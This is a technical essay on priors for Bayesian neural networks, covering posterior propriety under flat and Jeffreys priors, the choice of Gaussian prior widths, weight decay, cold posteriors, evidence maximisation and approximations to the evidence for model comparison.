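Let Z be the matrix of hidden-unit outputs at the n data points, with a column of ones for β₀ and one column for each of the k hidden units. Lee keeps the flat prior but sets it to zero unless

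det(ZᵀZ) > 0.0001 and every input weight is below 100,000 in absolute value.

He puts the same bound of 100,000 on the output weights, mostly for numerical stability, and no bound on σ. To enforce the bounds, his sampler only has to reject proposed weights that violate them. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) repeats his warning about improper posteriors and describes a truncated flat prior as typically sufficient.

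To prove that the restricted posterior is proper, Lee splits the likelihood into a normal density for the output weights and a remainder. The remainder is

(2πσ²)^(−(n−k−1)/2) · det(ZᵀZ)^(−1/2) · exp(−R/(2σ²)),

where R is again the residual sum of squares at the best output weights. Lee's paper prints the exponent of the determinant as +1/2 here and as −1/2 in the normal density. The signs should be the other way round. The slip hides the purpose of the first bound. With +1/2, a small determinant would make the integrand small and the bound would do almost nothing. With −1/2, the integrand grows without limit as the hidden units approach linear dependence, and the bound keeps this factor below 100. For one hidden unit and one input, the factor behaves like 1/|γ₁| near zero slope, so the integral really is infinite without the bound.

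The printed proof has another gap. Lee replaces the exponential by 1 before integrating over σ, which leaves a power of 1/σ whose integral diverges at σ = 0. Keeping the exponential makes the integral finite wherever R is positive, but the proof then also requires that no network within the bounds fits the data perfectly. With Gaussian noise and more data points than weights, that is true with probability one, so Lee's conclusion is still correct in the usual case.

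The bounds can change the posterior probabilities of the functions a network computes, even though they don't rule any of those functions out. Lee thinks the bounds matter very little, because a logistic function is numerically equal to 1 once its argument passes 40, so the excluded networks compute the same functions as some that remain. But suppose two neighbouring inputs between 0 and 1 are 0.01 apart. The units that rise between them, with slopes up to 100,000, occupy an area of 50 million in the plane of γ₀ and γ₁, while all the units with both weights below 40 occupy an area of 6,400. A gradual unit therefore needs a likelihood roughly 8,000 times higher to have the same posterior probability as the step, and raising the bound to a million multiplies this figure by 100. A large data set can outweigh this difference, but the bound is still a prior assumption in favour of steps.

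Lee's sampler would probably not reveal this. It changes each input weight by random steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value he suggests tuning. At that setting, a run of 40,000 steps, the length he used on one data set, moves a weight by about 10, so a chain that starts at moderate weights will not get close to 100,000.

### Are the Jeffreys posteriors improper?

In *Priors for Neural Networks*, Lee claims that the Jeffreys-rule prior and the independence Jeffreys prior both lead to improper posteriors. He points to an infinite region of input weights where the determinants are positive, and concludes that their integrals must be infinite. This does not follow, because a positive function on an infinite region can have a finite integral. For example, e^(−x) is positive for every x > 0, and its integral over that range is 1.

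The simplest case to check has one logistic unit and one input, with the output weights held fixed. Up to a constant, both rules then give the input weights the density √det(FᵀF). Row i of F is sᵢ·(1, xᵢ), where sᵢ is the derivative of the logistic function at the pre-activation γ₀ + γ₁xᵢ, the number that enters the unit. By the Cauchy–Binet formula,

√det(FᵀF) ≤ Σ sᵢ sⱼ |xⱼ − xᵢ|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of data points. For each pair, change variables from γ₀ and γ₁ to the two pre-activations. The factor |xⱼ − xᵢ| disappears, and what remains is the product of two integrals of the logistic function's derivative. The function rises from 0 to 1, so each integral is 1. The total is at most the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. The region is infinite, as Lee notes, but the density falls off fast enough for the integral over it to be finite.

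The same method settles the Jeffreys-rule posterior for all d weights together when the noise variance is fixed at one. Now the determinant is det(JᵀJ), and Cauchy–Binet gives one term for each choice of d data points. Change variables from the d weights to the network's d fitted values at those points. The likelihood is at most a constant times

exp(−½ Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)²),

summed over the chosen points, and the integral of this over all possible fitted values is (2π)^(d/2). The posterior integral is therefore finite if there is an upper limit on how many different weight settings produce the same fitted values. (Weights at which the determinant is zero add nothing to the integral and do not count.) For logistic units, a theorem of Askold Khovanskii on equations built from exponentials supplies such a limit.

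So Lee's claim is wrong for the Jeffreys-rule prior with known noise. It is also wrong with unknown noise, as long as the residual sum of squares R cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. Integrating over the precision τ turns the likelihood and the large power of τ in the prior into R^(−(n+d)/2), which still decays fast enough for the posterior to be normalised. The prior remains improper because the output weights have no upper limit.

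The independence prior, by contrast, is flat in the output weights, and integrating them out leaves the factor det(ZᵀZ)^(−1/2). With one input, this factor behaves like 1/|γ₁| near zero slope, while √det(FᵀF) stays positive there, so the posterior is improper. Lee also claims that it is improper, but the cause is almost flat units, not an infinite region. With two or more inputs, the factor is one over the length of a vector of slopes, which has a finite integral around zero. For a single hidden unit with known noise, changing variables to the pre-activations shows that the posterior is proper, provided the inputs and the column of ones are linearly independent.

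We can compare the priors directly for the one-unit network. The table lists how the integrand behaves as a function of b after integrating over a, with the Jeffreys priors computed for standard normal inputs. The integrand must be integrable at both ends of the range of b.

| Prior on a and b | Near b = 0 | For large \|b\| | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1/\|b\| | constant | improper |
| Jeffreys-rule | \|b\| | \|b\|^(−3/2) | proper |
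| Independence Jeffreys | 1/\|b\| | \|b\|^(−3/2) | improper |
| Flat for a, Gaussian for b | 1/\|b\| | falls like the Gaussian | improper |
| Gaussian for both | constant | falls like the Gaussian | proper |

The Jeffreys-rule prior has a factor |b|³, which outweighs the 1/b² from integrating over a and so keeps the integral finite near b = 0. The independence prior lacks this factor, so switching to it can make the posterior improper.

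The fourth row shows that, with one input, a flat prior on the output weights and a Gaussian prior on the input weights give an improper posterior. The Gaussian density is positive at zero slope, so it does not cancel the 1/|γ₁|. The result contradicts another of Lee's statements, that this basic prior, which corresponds to a common form of weight decay, gives a proper posterior. The curves that Lee plots to compare priors come from data with a single input, the day of the year. For the independence prior and the weight-decay prior, the curves must depend partly on truncation or on the sampler's limited run, because an improper posterior has no mean to plot.

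### Samplers give no warning

Draws from an improper posterior can look perfectly reasonable. *Posterior Impropriety of some Sparse Bayesian Learning Models* (2020) cites Hobert and Casella (1996) for this result and concludes that only theoretical analysis can detect the problem. The developers of a kernel-based classifier had recommended a version with a Jeffreys prior on a set of precision parameters, and the 2020 paper proves that this version has an improper posterior.

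Dropout, a method of training neural networks that multiplies units by random noise, has been interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference with the prior 1/|w| for every weight. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that with this prior the posterior is improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and nonzero at w = 0 for some weight, which is the case for standard architectures. They attribute the method's good results to the approximation, which happens to cancel some of the posterior's defects.

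Hron and colleagues also examine the effect of truncating the prior. Their example is a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, a success at x = 1. Their formula gives a posterior mean of 10.7 when |w| is restricted to the range from 0.01 to 100, 72 when the range is 0.001 to 1000, and 3.6 when it is 10⁻¹⁰ to 100. Widening the limits at suitable rates can make the mean converge to zero or to any positive number, or go to infinity. The independence posterior of the one-unit network has the same form, 1/|b|, near zero, so there too the lower cutoff determines how much probability goes to nearly straight lines.

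A practical test is to refit the model with much wider bounds and a sampler that can reach them. If the result changes, the bounds are part of the prior and need a justification. A stable result is weaker evidence that the bounds don't matter, because the integral of 1/|b| diverges only logarithmically and so grows very slowly as the bounds widen.

### Determinants that are zero everywhere

All of this assumes that the Jeffreys formula gives a positive density for some weights, but for many networks it gives zero everywhere. The formula then defines no prior, not even one with an infinite integral, which would still give the relative probabilities of different weights. More data doesn't help, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

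One cause is the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, which makes the determinant zero for any inputs. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2019) describes this symmetry as a curve through weight space along which the network's predictions stay the same.

A network can also have too many weights for its data. Analysts normally compute the Fisher matrix from the training inputs, because they do not know the true input distribution. In regression, each data point contributes one row to J per output, so the rank of JᵀJ is at most the number of data points times the number of outputs. If there are more weights than that, the determinant is zero everywhere. For classifiers, Sun and Nielsen derive a slightly stricter limit of N(m − 1) for N data points and m classes, because the m class probabilities must sum to one. With a thousand images in ten classes, the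 rank is at most 9,000, so the Fisher matrix of a classifier with 100,000 weights has at least 91,000 zero eigenvalues at every weight setting.

This second cause depends on which inputs are used. With a single training input, the one-unit network has a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, so its determinant is zero for all a and b. When the matrix is averaged over standard normal inputs, its determinant is positive everywhere except on the cross. An analyst who knows the input distribution, or has many unlabelled inputs, may therefore be able to compute a Jeffreys prior that the training inputs alone do not provide, although this makes no difference for ReLU units.

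Because of rounding errors, a computer may return a tiny nonzero number when the determinant is zero. Computing the rank of J at several random weight settings is therefore safer than looking at the determinant.

### Repairs and what they cost

Truncating the prior is the simplest way to fix an infinite integral. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) truncates an improper Jeffreys prior at fixed bounds so that cosmological models can be compared. The paper describes the bounds as subjective, but the result as less subjective than a uniform prior because the Fisher information still sets the weighting inside them. The relative densities inside the bounds remain invariant, but the region itself is invariant only if one converts the bounds along with the weights. If Lee's inputs change from metres to millimetres, a limit of 100,000 on a slope allows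 hidden units a thousand times steeper than it did in metres. The bounds also affect the evidence, even where they do not change the posterior.

If the determinant is zero everywhere, truncation cannot help, but one can remove the redundant directions, for instance by fixing the size of each ReLU unit's incoming weights. This removes only a direction that never affected the function. In f(x) = abx, fixing either a = 1 or b = 1 gives the same flat prior on the slope.

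When the Fisher matrix is singular because there is too little data, the choice of which directions to remove does matter. Suppose the model is f(x) = w₁ + w₂x and the only observation is y = 3 at x = 1. The Fisher matrix has rank one, so one weight must be removed. Keeping w₁ leaves the constant functions, and the best prediction at x = 2 is 3. Keeping w₂ leaves the lines through the origin, and the best prediction is 6. The Jeffreys prior on the reduced model is invariant under a change of that model's coordinates, but it no longer covers all the original functions. Sun and Nielsen restrict the prior in this way to a lower-dimensional set of weights on which the matrix is invertible, and they state that their results depend on which set is chosen.

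A third repair adds εE to the Fisher information matrix, where E is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number, giving the density √det(I(w) + εE). This density is positive everywhere and easy to program, but it lacks the invariance that motivated the Jeffreys prior. For f(x) = abx with standard normal inputs, it equals √(ε(ε + a² + b²)), which is symmetric in a and b. If the analyst first rewrites b as 10b′, applies the same rule and converts back, the density becomes proportional to √(ε + 100a² + b²). For small ε, the density at (1, 0) is then about ten times as high as at (0, 1), although the network and the data are unchanged. Sun and Nielsen note a similar dependence when only the eigenvalues above a threshold ε are counted.

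The added term does not guarantee a proper posterior, either. In this example, the likelihood depends only on the product ab, so it is constant along each curve of constant ab. These curves run to infinity, and the prior density grows along them. The integral of the likelihood times the prior is therefore infinite for any data set, so one has to truncate the weights as well.

Someone willing to give up invariance can simply choose a proper prior. With Gaussian noise of variance one, the likelihood of n observations is at most (2π)^(−n/2), so its average over a proper prior is finite. A Gaussian prior on every weight, including the output weights, therefore gives a proper posterior for any network and any data set, whatever the rank of the Fisher matrix. Sun and Nielsen object that the meaning of a Gaussian prior changes when the weights are reparameterised, and that it counts equivalent networks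 more than once.

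## Setting a Gaussian prior and its width

A Gaussian prior gives each of the d weights an independent normal distribution,

φ(w) = (2πs²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖w‖²/(2s²)),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and s is the prior width. Besides being proper, this density is positive everywhere, including on the cross where the Jeffreys prior of the one-unit network is zero. Analysts usually choose a separate s for each layer.

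### Weight decay

Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' theorem gives

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + ‖w‖²/(2s²) + constant.

The first term on the right is the loss ordinary training minimises. The second is a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay or L2 regularisation. In gradient descent with step size η, the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − η/s² at each step, so weights the data do not support decay towards zero. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) calls weight decay a strong default and interprets it the same way.

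Software usually takes a coefficient c and minimises the loss plus c‖w‖². If the loss is a sum over the data, c corresponds to a prior width of 1/√(2c), which is 7.1 for c = 0.01. If the loss is an average over n examples, the width is 1/√(2nc), which is 0.22 for the same c and n = 1000. To recover the prior from a reported coefficient, one therefore also needs to know how the program scales the loss.

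Weight decay finds only the peak of the posterior. Bayesian prediction and the evidence both depend on the whole posterior, which usually has to be sampled. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) sampled the weights of an image classifier with 239,370 parameters, and 500 iterations took 11 days on one graphics card. A Gaussian prior adds almost nothing to that time, because the gradient of its logarithm is −w/s².

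### A wide Gaussian is not neutral

Making s large to express no opinion about the weights is risky. For example, suppose the log-odds of the coin from the first section have a Gaussian prior of width s.

| Prior | Probability that p is below 0.01 or above 0.99 | Probability that p is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on the log-odds, s = 1 | 0.000004 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian on the log-odds, s = 3 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
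| Gaussian on the log-odds, s = 10 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Jeffreys | 0.13 | 0.59 |

With a width of s = 10, the prior puts 65% of its probability on coins that almost always land on the same side. With s = 1, it gives such coins almost no probability. A width of about 3 comes close to the Jeffreys prior on both measures, but one could not guess this from the number alone.

The same calculation applies to a network that classifies inputs into two classes, because its output is normally a log-odds.

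### Scaling the width with the number of hidden units

Let the output of such a classifier be

f(x) = v₀ + v₁h₁(x) + … + vₘhₘ(x),

with m tanh hidden units. If the output weights v₁, …, vₘ have width s_v and the bias v₀ has width s₀, the prior variance of the output at a fixed input is

Var f(x) = s₀² + m · s_v² · E[h(x)²].

The variance of the log-odds grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, m. Suppose the bias is zero and the units are steep enough for each hⱼ(x) to be close to −1 or 1. The log-odds then have a standard deviation of s_v√m. With s_v = 1, the prior probability that the network gives one of the two classes a probability above 99% is 15% for 10 hidden units, 65% for 100 and 96% for 10,000.

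Neal's solution is to set s_v = ω/√m for some fixed ω. With ω = 3, the probability of an extreme prediction is 13% for every m. *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (Neal, 2012) plots functions drawn from networks with one hidden unit and an output width of 4, and from networks with 100 hidden units and an output width of 0.4, so that the vertical scale stays the same.

Default settings often don't account for this. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes Bayes by Backpropagation, a popular method for approximating the posterior, whose default prior is a mixture of two Gaussians with widths 0.1 and 1.5. If the two make up equal shares of the mixture, each weight has a standard deviation of 1.06, and 100 steep hidden units again produce log-odds with a standard deviation above 10.

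The scaling is essential for model selection. If networks with 10 and 100 hidden units have the same s_v, their priors also imply functions of different sizes, and comparing their evidence cannot separate this effect from that of the number of units.

Once the width is scaled, the central limit theorem makes the prior on functions approach a Gaussian process as m grows. In the limit, the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Neal concludes that networks need not be kept small. He argues that real functions are seldom sums of three tanh curves, so one should use many hidden units and let the prior prevent overfitting. This is a good argument when the aim is prediction, but it does not address how many hidden units the data require.

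A drawback of the Gaussian limit is that each output weight shrinks towards zero, so no single hidden unit matters or can represent a feature of the data on its own. Neal's alternative is a Cauchy prior on the output weights, with a width proportional to 1/m for m hidden units. Its heavy tails let a few units keep large weights however large m is.

### Simulating functions from the prior

The input weights control the shape of the function. With one input, the unit tanh(a + ux) changes sign at x = −a/u, and most of its rise takes place over a distance of about 2/|u|. If the priors on a and u have widths s_a and s_u, the position of the sign change has a Cauchy distribution, and half of the units change sign within s_a/s_u of zero. In one of Neal's examples, s_a is 3 and s_u is 7, so half of the sign changes are within 0.43 of zero. Multiplying both widths by five makes every unit five times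 as steep without moving the sign changes.

Many people can judge whether a curve looks plausible, even though few have beliefs about such weights. The analyst can therefore draw weights from the prior, plot twenty or so of the resulting functions over the range of the data, and adjust the widths until the curves look reasonable. Neal does this for networks with 1000 hidden units and finds that a prior width of 5 on the input weights gives much "wigglier" functions than a width of 1. For a classifier, a histogram of the predicted probabilities would reveal the overconfidence shown in the table. The check is weaker with many inputs, because the analyst can plot only slices of the function.

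### Priors on the width

If we don't know how wiggly the function should be, we can give the width a prior too. Neal uses a prior on the width that spans a few orders of magnitude, and samples the width together with the weights. This is a hierarchical prior, and Lee notes that each added level reduces the influence of the numbers chosen at the top. But he also warns that the hyperparameters the user sets in Neal's prior can greatly change the fitted curve.

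Neal's automatic relevance determination extends the idea to the choice of inputs. All the weights leaving input i share a width sᵢ. The precisions 1/sᵢ² have a gamma distribution with an unknown mean, so the data on every input help to estimate a typical width. If the data don't support using input i, the posterior for sᵢ moves towards small values and the network largely ignores that input. Neal used widths of this kind to predict whether a molecule produces a biological response, with 1,776 features, 3,000 training cases and a network of 17,457 parameters. Neal's *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* reports that the Bayesian approach is effective at finding the relevant inputs automatically.

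Averaging over an unknown width changes the prior on the weights. If s² has an inverse-gamma distribution, the weights have a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The weights are also no longer independent, because one large weight makes it more likely that s is large and that the other weights are large too. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) cites a proof that an inverse-gamma prior on the variances of the last layer and of the noise changes the limit of a very wide network from a Gaussian process to a Student t process. The prior in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) belongs to a larger family of priors that also average Gaussians over random widths, to push most weights close to zero.

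The prior on the width must be proper. Suppose k weights share a width s, and the prior on log s is flat over the whole real line. Integrating out s gives the weights a prior density proportional to 1/‖w‖^k, which makes the posterior improper whenever the likelihood is positive at w = 0. The 1/|w| prior in the dropout example is the case k = 1.

### Choosing the width by maximising the evidence

Sampling the width is slow. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, sets it to the value that gives the data the highest evidence, a method he credits to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. Write α = 1/s² and let w* be the peak of the posterior for a given α. Let μ₁, …, μₖ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(D | w), which measure how firmly the data fix each direction in weight space. For a linear model with known Gaussian noise, the log evidence is, up to a constant,

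log p(D | w*) − α‖w*‖²/2 + (k/2) log α − ½ Σ log(μᵢ + α).

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives the update rule

s² = ‖w*‖² / k_eff, with k_eff = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α).

The number k_eff is the effective number of parameters. A direction adds almost one to this number if the data determine it well (μᵢ much larger than α) and zero if the data contain no information about it (μᵢ = 0). The rule is therefore an ordinary variance estimate that divides by the number of weights the data determine. Since w* and k_eff depend on s, one alternates between finding the weights and updating the width.

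In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay gives an example with four quantities, each measured once with unit noise. The measurements are 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Starting from s² = 1, the rule gives 4.5, 7.4 and 8.0, then settles at 8.04 with k_eff = 3.6. A simpler calculation, subtracting the noise variance of 1 from the average squared measurement of 9.04, also gives 8.04. The estimates of the four quantities shrink a little, to ±2.8 and ±2.5.

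MacKay then adds four quantities that nobody has measured. They should not affect the others, and under the update rule they don't, because their eigenvalues are zero. He compares this with a rival method that integrates out the width before finding the peak of the posterior. That method effectively divides by eight, the total number of quantities, instead of by k_eff. The estimates shrink to ±0.04 with error bars of 0.11, even though the measurements were around 3. A network with many poorly determined weights is in the same position, so the rival method would make its weight decay far too strong.

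MacKay notes, among other advantages, that the method needs no validation set and can set many widths at once. MacKay (1999), in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*, finds that it adds negligible error to predictions under straightforward conditions, one of which is a large k_eff. The uncertainty in log α is about √(2/k_eff), so the width in the example is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, whereas 200 effective parameters would fix it to within about 5%. If the four measurements had been no larger than the noise, with a sum of squares below 4, the evidence would have been highest at s = 0, and the method would have estimated every quantity as exactly zero.

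The formula assumes a Gaussian posterior, but Neal objects that this does not capture a network's true posterior very well. The method also uses the data to set the prior, so the maximised evidence is somewhat too favourable. MacKay corrects for this by multiplying the evidence by a factor that depends on the prior for log α and the error bar of log α.

### Rescaling the weights

Sun and Nielsen's objection is that a Gaussian prior changes its meaning when someone rewrites the weights, and it applies however we choose the width. The straight line discussed earlier, for example, can be written as f(x) = wx or f(x) = abx. If every weight has a Gaussian prior of width one, the slope has mean zero and standard deviation one in both versions. But the probability that the slope is within 0.1 of zero is 8% in the first version and 22% in the second, because a product can be close to zero when only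 one of its factors is.

In a ReLU unit with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Under a Gaussian prior of width one, the first pair has a density about e^49 times higher, so weight decay pulls the two weights towards equal size. Under a prior of width s, the smallest possible penalty for a given product uv is |uv|/s², so the penalty on the function is proportional to the absolute value of the product rather than its square. Such penalties tend to set coefficients exactly to zero, unlike weight decay in a linear regression.

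The reply is that a prior on weights is only a way to state a prior on functions. The two versions of the straight line express different beliefs, and the analyst can use simulation to see which is closer to the intended one. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to express a belief. It also means that "a Gaussian prior of width one" is incomplete without the parameterisation and the scale of the inputs.

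### Cold posteriors

The posterior under a Gaussian prior can also predict badly. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of deep networks with care and found that their predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved when they replaced the posterior by

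p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) φ(w)]^(1/T)

with a temperature T below one. This "cold" posterior has its peak in the same place but is narrower. At T = 0.01, every observation counts as if it had occurred a hundred times, and the width of a Gaussian prior falls from s to s/10.

If the prior and the likelihood were right and the computation exact, lowering the posterior temperature should not help on average. One explanation when it does help is that the Gaussian prior is wrong. *Priors Matter* (2025) finds that networks learning to play simple games by trial and error clearly perform better as the temperature falls, and it treats misspecified priors as the problem to solve.

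Other explanations attribute the effect to the likelihood or the data. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that the usual models imply far more label noise than carefully labelled benchmarks contain, and that cooling compensates for this. It also points out that in Gaussian process regression, a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior under a different prior, so tuning the temperature resembles MacKay's tuning of the prior's width. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict almost optimally without cooling, and traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

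Data augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect without it, in a linear regression with the correct prior and likelihood. The cause is a common approximation that treats the weights as independent in the posterior. In an example with two inputs that are always equal, 100 observations at ±1, unit noise and a prior of width one, the data determine the sum of the two weights very well but their difference not at all. The approximation cannot represent this, and it makes the predictive variance at inputs like the training data 1.99 times its correct value. Cooling to T ≈ ½ corrects the error. At inputs unlike the training data, the approximation can be overconfident, in which case a temperature above one works better.

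In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers with seven approximate methods, four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student t) and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without data augmentation. The prior family made little difference, but the method mattered much more. The cold posterior effect was strong for methods that treat the weights as independent and small for methods that train several networks and push their weights apart. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method and the temperature before putting effort into the prior family.

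That advice does not cover the width, because they kept each prior's settings fixed. The prior's family could still matter when the computation is more accurate. They cite earlier work by Fortuin and others in which heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect under a sampling method that needs more computation.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the cold posterior effect occurs only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, whatever the reason. So if a network predicts much better at T = 0.01 than at T = 1, and the computation is accurate, the model at T = 1 fits the data poorly, and a model ranking based on its evidence deserves little trust.

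### Small weights and simple functions

Some evidence also favours Gaussian priors. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random Gaussian weights for a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. Such a network assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions it might compute. They counted a function as simple if its list of 128 outputs compresses well. In 100 million draws, simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones.

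The strength of this preference matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. When the prior's width parameter was 1, the probability of a function fell roughly like 2^(−K), which cancelled the growth and made every level of complexity about equally likely. At a width of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that most draws were complex. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network with the wider prior made many more mistakes on the other 64 when the target was simple. With ReLU units, the prior's width made almost no difference.

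In tests on two standard image datasets, tanh networks also generalised worse as the Gaussian for their initial weights became wider. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihoods for these larger networks, so the explanation is less certain for them. These networks were also trained by gradient descent, and the Gaussian set only their starting weights.

Even if random weights tend to produce simple functions, a penalty on large weights may not select the simplest correct network. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty on six artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets. For each language, they started the search from a "golden" network that reproduced the true next-symbol probabilities. A good objective should keep this network or find an equally good one.

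One experiment compared the L2 penalty with description length, which counts the bits needed to write down the network and the data. The two can rank the same weights differently. The L2 penalty is lower for 0.02234 than for 0.1 because 0.02234 is smaller, but description length is lower for 0.1 because 1/10 is shorter to write than 1117/50,000. The table lists the percentage by which the selected network's loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum, both when a genetic algorithm could change the whole network and when it could change only the weights.

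| Language | L2, whole network | Description length, whole network | L2, weights only | Description length, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One kind of bracket | 10.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 21.3 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Nested additions | 1.4 | −0.4 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Toy English | 21.0 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 0.8 |

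Description length did as well or better in every case, although it too sometimes moved away from the golden network. The exact percentages for L2 deserve some caution because all six L2 networks in the first column gave probability zero to a symbol that did occur, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so the size of the gap depends partly on that number. They also used only one random seed.

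In a third experiment, gradient descent started from the golden weights of three languages. With an L2 coefficient of 1, the test loss ended 0.3%, 2.1% and 4.4% above the optimum, compared with 0.2%, 0.1% and 1.0% without a penalty. The training loss also rose in two of the languages, which suggests that the penalty was too strong. A coefficient of 1 corresponds to a prior width of 0.71 if the program sums the loss, and 0.03 if it averages over 500 training strings. A wider prior might have raised the test loss less.

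The first column shows a different kind of failure. With two kinds of bracket, the L2 search produced a network that took 2,248 bits to describe, against 579 for the golden network, and fitted the training strings 5.9% better than the true probabilities do. The search could add units with small weights with almost no increase in the penalty, because L2 measures only the size of the weights. A Bayesian comparing these networks under a Gaussian prior would use the evidence, which averages over all the values the extra weights could have taken. The experiment therefore counts against selecting a network by its penalised loss, but it does not test selection by the evidence.

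## Computing the evidence and comparing two networks

Selecting a network by its evidence instead of its penalised loss requires computing an integral with one dimension per weight. For a regular model with plenty of data, a short formula approximates this integral.

### The formula for a regular model

Let ŵ be the weights with the highest likelihood. If the model contains the true distribution and n is large, the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around ŵ:

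log p(D | w) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ I(ŵ)(w − ŵ).

The likelihood then has a bell-shaped peak whose width is of order 1/√n in every direction. The prior density barely changes across so narrow a peak, so it can be treated as constant at φ(ŵ). What remains is a Gaussian integral, equal to (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det I(ŵ), and taking logarithms gives

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (d/2) log(n/2π) + log( φ(ŵ) / √det I(ŵ) ).

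The prior appears only in the last term. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Jeffreys already used this kind of approximation for tests of one extra parameter.

A normalised Jeffreys prior is √det I(w) / V, where V = ∫ √det I(w) dw is the model's total Fisher volume. The last term then equals −log V regardless of where the best fit lies. Balasubramanian interprets this term as a preference for models that occupy less volume in the space of distributions. The number of distributions that can be distinguished with n observations is proportional to V·n^(d/2), by his earlier ellipsoid argument, and the whole penalty is the logarithm of such a count. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) similarly describes the Occam factor as one divided by the number of distinguishable distributions.

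For the coin, V = π. With 100 tosses the count is π√(100/2π) ≈ 12.5, so the penalty is log 12.5 ≈ 2.53 nats. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The table lists how far the exact log evidence for a particular sequence of 100 tosses falls below the log-likelihood of the best fit.

| Prior | 50 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 2.53 | 2.53 |
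| Flat in p | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Gaussian on the log-odds, s = 1 | 1.63 | 3.40 |

The Gaussian penalty doubles because ten heads in 100 tosses put the log-odds at −2.2, more than two prior standard deviations from zero. For the same reason, a network's evidence under a Gaussian prior depends on the size of its fitted weights.

Fisher volume can distinguish between models that have the same number of parameters. Suppose one model of a coin allows any probability of heads, and another allows only probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Their Fisher volumes are 3.14 and 0.40. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, both models have the same best fit, but the evidence for the restricted model is more than seven times as large.

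If neither model contains the true distribution, the curvature of the log-likelihood no longer matches the Fisher information. Balasubramanian treats the two separately and obtains an additional term, which favours models with many distinguishable distributions close to the true one.

A network with k tanh hidden units has at least 2^k·k! equivalent best fits, because flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, or reordering the units, leaves the output unchanged. Under a Gaussian prior, each of these peaks contributes equally to the evidence, so including them all raises the log evidence by log(2^k·k!). This correction grows by log 6, or 1.8 nats, between two hidden units and three, and a calculation that uses only one peak omits it. Under a normalised Jeffreys prior the correction cancels, because V also includes every copy. The formula also needs an invertible Fisher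 matrix at the best fit, and the matrix is not invertible when a hidden unit is not needed.

### BIC

Dropping every term that does not grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

log p(D | ŵ) − (d/2) log n.

Many programs report this number multiplied by −2, so that lower is better. For the coin at n = 100, the BIC penalty is ½ log 100, or 2.30 nats, compared with 2.53 under the Jeffreys prior. The gap can be much larger for a network. If the data determine all 71 weights of Lee's network well, increasing the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior from 10 to 100 can lower the log evidence by about 71·log 10, or 163 nats, while BIC stays the same.

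### Why an improper prior gives no Bayes factor

Suppose an analyst compares networks with two and three hidden units, using the improper priors c₂g₂(w) and c₃g₃(w). Each constant cancels from its own posterior, but the Bayes factor still depends on the ratio c₂/c₃, which is arbitrary because neither prior has a finite integral. The analyst could make the Bayes factor favor either network by choosing this ratio. Robert and Rousseau stress that the Bayes factor is undefined at any sample size. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* corrects Jeffreys, who had described it as infinite.

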